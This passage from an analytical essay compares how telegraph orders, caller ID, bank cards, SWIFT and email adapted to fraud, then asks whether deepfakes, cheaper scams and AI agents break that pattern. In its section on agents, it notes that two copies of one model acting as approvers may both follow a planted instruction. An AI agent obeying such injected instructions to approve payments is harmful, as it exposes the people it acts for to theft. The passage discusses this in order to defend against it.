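Only telegraph money orders have a complete set of dates. The Post Office introduced a check with a measurable effect just under six years after the launch, and three years and nine months after the first recorded fraud. For caller ID, ten and a half years passed between the ban and the main deadline for signing calls. British banks were dealing with forged magnetic stripes in the late 1980s, some fifteen years before they introduced the chip, and counterfeiting rose after that introduction before it fell.

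Even for telegraph orders, the evidence that the confirming telegram reduced fraud is weak. Two gangs obtained large sums with forged orders in the six years before it was introduced, and nobody did so in the next five. If such frauds had continued at the same average rate, there would still have been nearly a one-in-five chance of five years without one. White's failed attempt at Kilburn is better evidence, because the confirming telegram stopped a forgery there.

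Inventing the check accounted for very little of the delay. Staff had suggested it by January 1892, two months after Bryant's fraud, but the Post Office took another three and a half years to decide that it was worth the trouble.

### Why were some networks slower than others?

One explanation is that a network adapts quickly when whoever can fix it bears the losses. In *Security Economics*, the security engineer Ross Anderson recalls wondering why American banks spent less on security than British banks, although they bore more of the cost of card fraud. The economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British banks could blame the customer for a disputed withdrawal, so they grew careless and suffered more fraud despite spending more on security. Liability therefore seems to affect how well a bank spends its money as well as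 how much.

Britain's refund rule for scam payments fits this explanation, since losses fell within a year and the firms with the most to lose improved the most. So do caller ID and email, where the companies that carry a fraudulent message rarely pay for the fraud. Telegraph money orders fit poorly, because the Post Office bore the losses and could change every form and rule, yet it acted slowly and later withdrew its best check. An institution that bears a loss will spend only what it expects to save, and by Gates's figures the Post Office was losing about £12 a year. Liability may therefore be a better predictor of how much fraud an institution will tolerate than of how soon it will act. SWIFT also fits poorly, because it had authentication codes before it had any recorded fraud losses.

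Central control should also speed up adaptation, because one body can order everyone to change at once, but it doesn't guarantee a quick change. SWIFT could give such an order to its members. American telephone carriers had no such body, and hundreds of them joined the signing system only around the time of an FCC order. The Post Office had complete control and still needed six years. Its telegraph service had struggled financially since nationalisation and competed with the post for customers, so its managers worried about delays, while the detectives' concern was theft. Its control also let the Post Office withdraw the confirming telegram as easily as it had introduced it.

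Large participants can impose a change on a network that has no single owner. Google and Yahoo run so many email mailboxes that bulk senders had to adopt their authentication checks.

The size of visible losses best explains when the Post Office acted. After two small frauds, it added only supervisors' signatures. It introduced the confirming telegram after gangs had taken larger sums. Email is an exception, since business email compromise remains widespread despite enormous reported losses. SWIFT is another, since it had strong authentication without large fraud losses to prompt it. Banks had built it mainly to reduce the errors and labour of telex.

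Low losses are also a poor guide to whether a safeguard is still needed, because a good safeguard prevents losses. Gates cited the Post Office's low losses as a reason to drop the confirming telegram. Something similar happened with international orders. After a case in 1910, the Post Office told the officers who countersigned these telegrams to write the payee's name and address on the back, so that nobody could change them unnoticed. This seems to have worked until the Post Office relaxed its rules to save time, and investigators reported another case in 1925.

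The delay a check imposes on honest users is a better guide to whether the check will last than to when it will be introduced. Supervisors' signatures hardly slowed a telegraph order, and the Post Office kept them in some form. It withdrew the confirming telegram, which made the payee wait. SWIFT's codes came with a service that was faster than telex. But test keys lasted for decades even though two clerks had to open a safe and do sums for each order. Call signing, which callers hardly notice, came more than ten years after the ban on spoofing, and its burden fell on carriers with old equipment.

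None of the four explanations covers every network. Liability and control seem to matter most to whether anyone acts, while visible losses affect the timing. But with five networks and four explanations, some combination could be made to fit almost any history.

### What the records leave out

The first recorded fraud is only the first that somebody noticed. A more careful telegraphist could have robbed the Post Office in 1890 without leaving any trace in the files. Adaptation could therefore have taken longer than the table shows, and the safeguards could have missed frauds that were never investigated.

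Most of these records also came from the institutions themselves, which had an interest in how the losses looked. British banks had been telling customers that their cash machine systems could not go wrong, but a few years later, by the mid-1990s, they admitted an error rate of one in 34,000 transactions. With about a billion transactions a year, that meant roughly 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other faults.

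A taxi driver in Great Yarmouth was prosecuted for stealing from a colleague after one such withdrawal. The bank said its systems were secure but backed down when it had to produce the evidence, and the case collapsed. If he had pleaded guilty, the official record would have attributed the withdrawal to theft and shown no fault in the machine.

Loss estimates can also be too high. Banks may hide losses to protect their reputations, but companies that sell security products gain from large estimates. One estimate of $1 trillion equalled about 7 per cent of American GDP and exceeded the value of the whole IT industry.

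The table is also biased because all five networks in it survived. A service that collapsed under fraud, or that officials never allowed to open, would be missing. For example, the Treasury at first refused to approve telegraph money orders in 1888, and if it had never relented, there would be no frauds on them to count. The table therefore makes successful adaptation look more certain than it was at the time.

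### Is AI one more new medium?

Predictions that nobody will be able to trust recordings are much older than AI. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) uses this history to argue that deepfakes are a new form of an old problem. Newspapers in the 1880s and 1890s routinely altered their photographs. They stopped mainly because news photographers built a professional identity around not faking pictures, and "faker" became an insult.

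On this view, a reader who believes a news photograph is relying on the habits of the people who take, edit and publish such pictures, as well as on the camera. Deepfakes lead more people to break the rules, which makes recordings less reliable, but people have coped with unreliable recordings before. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* makes the same case, calling deepfakes "the latest episode in an ongoing debate" about manipulation.

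The precedent is less reassuring about speed. A writer in 1884 said that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree, and manipulation became less common only after the 1930s, about fifty years later. Journalists acted faster against adding false details to stories, which was common in the 1880s but had become a professional offence by the late 1890s.

Professional norms also work best on people who can be sacked for breaking them, such as newspaper photographers, so they are less likely to restrain a scammer who clones a daughter's voice. Some of Habgood-Coote's evidence is also out of date. He argued that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, citing a 2022 video in which President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck. The Arup fraud alone is enough to counter that claim, though his argument about norms does not depend on it.

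Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for continuity in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but also normal in the essay's sense of the word.

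The confirming telegram illustrates the bottleneck Kapoor and colleagues describe, since the idea took two months and the approval took years. But this bottleneck slows honest institutions more than thieves, because a thief like Bryant could try a new method without a committee's permission. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, because they expect powerful models to remain widely available and want defences that work even so. They consider resilience the most neglected of these.

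### What if recordings stop settling arguments?

The philosopher Regina Rini sees a sharper break with the past. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she argues that recordings help keep people honest. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape revealed in 1974 that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Most recordings never expose anyone so dramatically, but people who know they might be recorded have a reason to tell the truth, even if nobody ever plays the recording.

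Rini worries more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe fakes. A politician caught on tape could claim that AI made the recording, and sometimes that might be true. If the excuse works often enough, the fear of being recorded will no longer discourage lying.

People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and this did not destroy trust in what others say. Rini gives several reasons why deepfakes might be worse. One is that asking for a second recording of the same event used to be a good way to test a doubtful one, but AI can quickly produce a second recording that agrees with the first. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini also points out that people could fall back on video when photographs became easy to fake, and doubts that there is anything to fall back on after video.

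Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree partly about what can serve as a backstop. Rini thinks it must be evidence that does not rest on somebody's word, while Habgood-Coote suggests that several imperfect sources could check one another. The history of payments supports him, because merchants could check a bill against its letter of advice even though either could be false. But the comparison helped only when a forger could not easily produce both. A similar check failed at Arup, where a finance worker compared a message with a video call and the same people had made both.

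Rini's argument applies mainly to public events. It is weaker for payments, because a bank that checks a digital signature loses nothing if people stop trusting video, whereas a court or newspaper could lose a great deal. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes are becoming harder to distinguish from real recordings, but looks to better institutions, not digital tools, for a new backstop.

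### Speed, scale and cost

Good evidence supports the claim that AI moves too fast for the old pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

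Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what Kapoor and colleagues would expect. The two accounts are compatible, and together they are worrying for fraud because criminals can use a new capability as soon as it appears, while a bank or telephone company may need years to respond.

Earlier media mostly changed little while institutions adapted. The gangs of 1894 and 1895 exploited much the same paperwork as Bryant had in 1891. But a safeguard against AI may be out of date before everyone has installed it, especially if it relies on something AI does badly, such as producing a face that turns convincingly. Call signing has been adopted slowly, but better voice cloning has not made the signatures easier to forge.

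AI might also shorten the time before the first fraud. That time was over two years on Britain's inland telegraph order service and eleven and a half years on the international one. Phillips thought dishonest people needed time to see the possibilities. Software that can search a system for weaknesses may need much less time, although this is an inference from what AI does in areas other than fraud.

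Scale is a weaker argument that AI will break the pattern. Robocallers were already making billions of calls a month with simple recordings. AI adds the ability to hold thousands of different conversations at once.

The fall in cost may matter more, because it changes who is worth cheating. If each personal approach takes £20 of a swindler's time and one in 1,000 succeeds, he profits only when the victim loses more than £20,000. If AI cuts the cost to 50p, he profits from any loss above £500, so people with modest savings become targets. A safeguard that stops half of the successful attempts would then raise the threshold only to £1,000, whereas it would have raised it to £40,000 when each attempt cost £20. Cheaper attempts therefore weaken any defence that only makes fraud somewhat less likely to succeed.

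### When the actor is not a person

Older media such as the telegraph and the telephone only carried messages between people, whereas an AI agent can write the message, receive it and make the payment. The closest precedent is the clerk, who also acted for others and could exceed his authority or be fooled.

The Post Office controlled its clerks partly through the fear of fines, dismissal and prison. An AI agent has no wages to lose and no reason to fear prison, so those penalties have to fall on the company that built it or the person who uses it. They improve the agent's behaviour only if that company or person can correct it.

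Rules that require two approvals are also less secure when the approvers are AI agents. Normally, someone who deceives one approver must still deceive the other, but two copies of the same model may follow the same planted instruction. A company could use different models or have a person give one of the approvals, though involving a person brings back some of the delay that the agent was supposed to remove.

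This is probably the clearest departure from the historical pattern, but also the hardest to test, because agents have made relatively few payments so far.

### Does AI speed up the defence?

AI can help defenders find problems. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, defenders had a head start because the models that found them were not yet public. Defenders would not have that head start if a widely available model could find the weakness.

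Detecting fakes is a less promising use. Rini quotes the forensics expert Hany Farid warning that fakers can use machine learning to alter a fake until it passes the detector. A detector can still catch careless criminals and those with older tools, but its makers have to keep updating it and every bank that uses it has to install the updates, while a swindler needs only one fake that passes.

AI helps less with installation than with the other delays in the table. It could write the software for a small telephone carrier's upgrade, which might make the upgrade cheaper, but it can't give the carrier a reason to pay for an upgrade that mostly benefits other companies' customers. It also can't make a committee treat two small frauds as a warning.

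AI could further reduce the delay for honest users. The confirming telegram made people wait while clerks exchanged messages, but software now does the checking for Confirmation of Payee. An AI agent could take on checks that still need a person's time, such as ringing a supplier on a known number whenever an invoice shows new bank details, and it could make the calls that a busy clerk may skip. If another agent answers for the supplier, though, the call is only as reliable as that agent's information, and a thief may already have given it false details.
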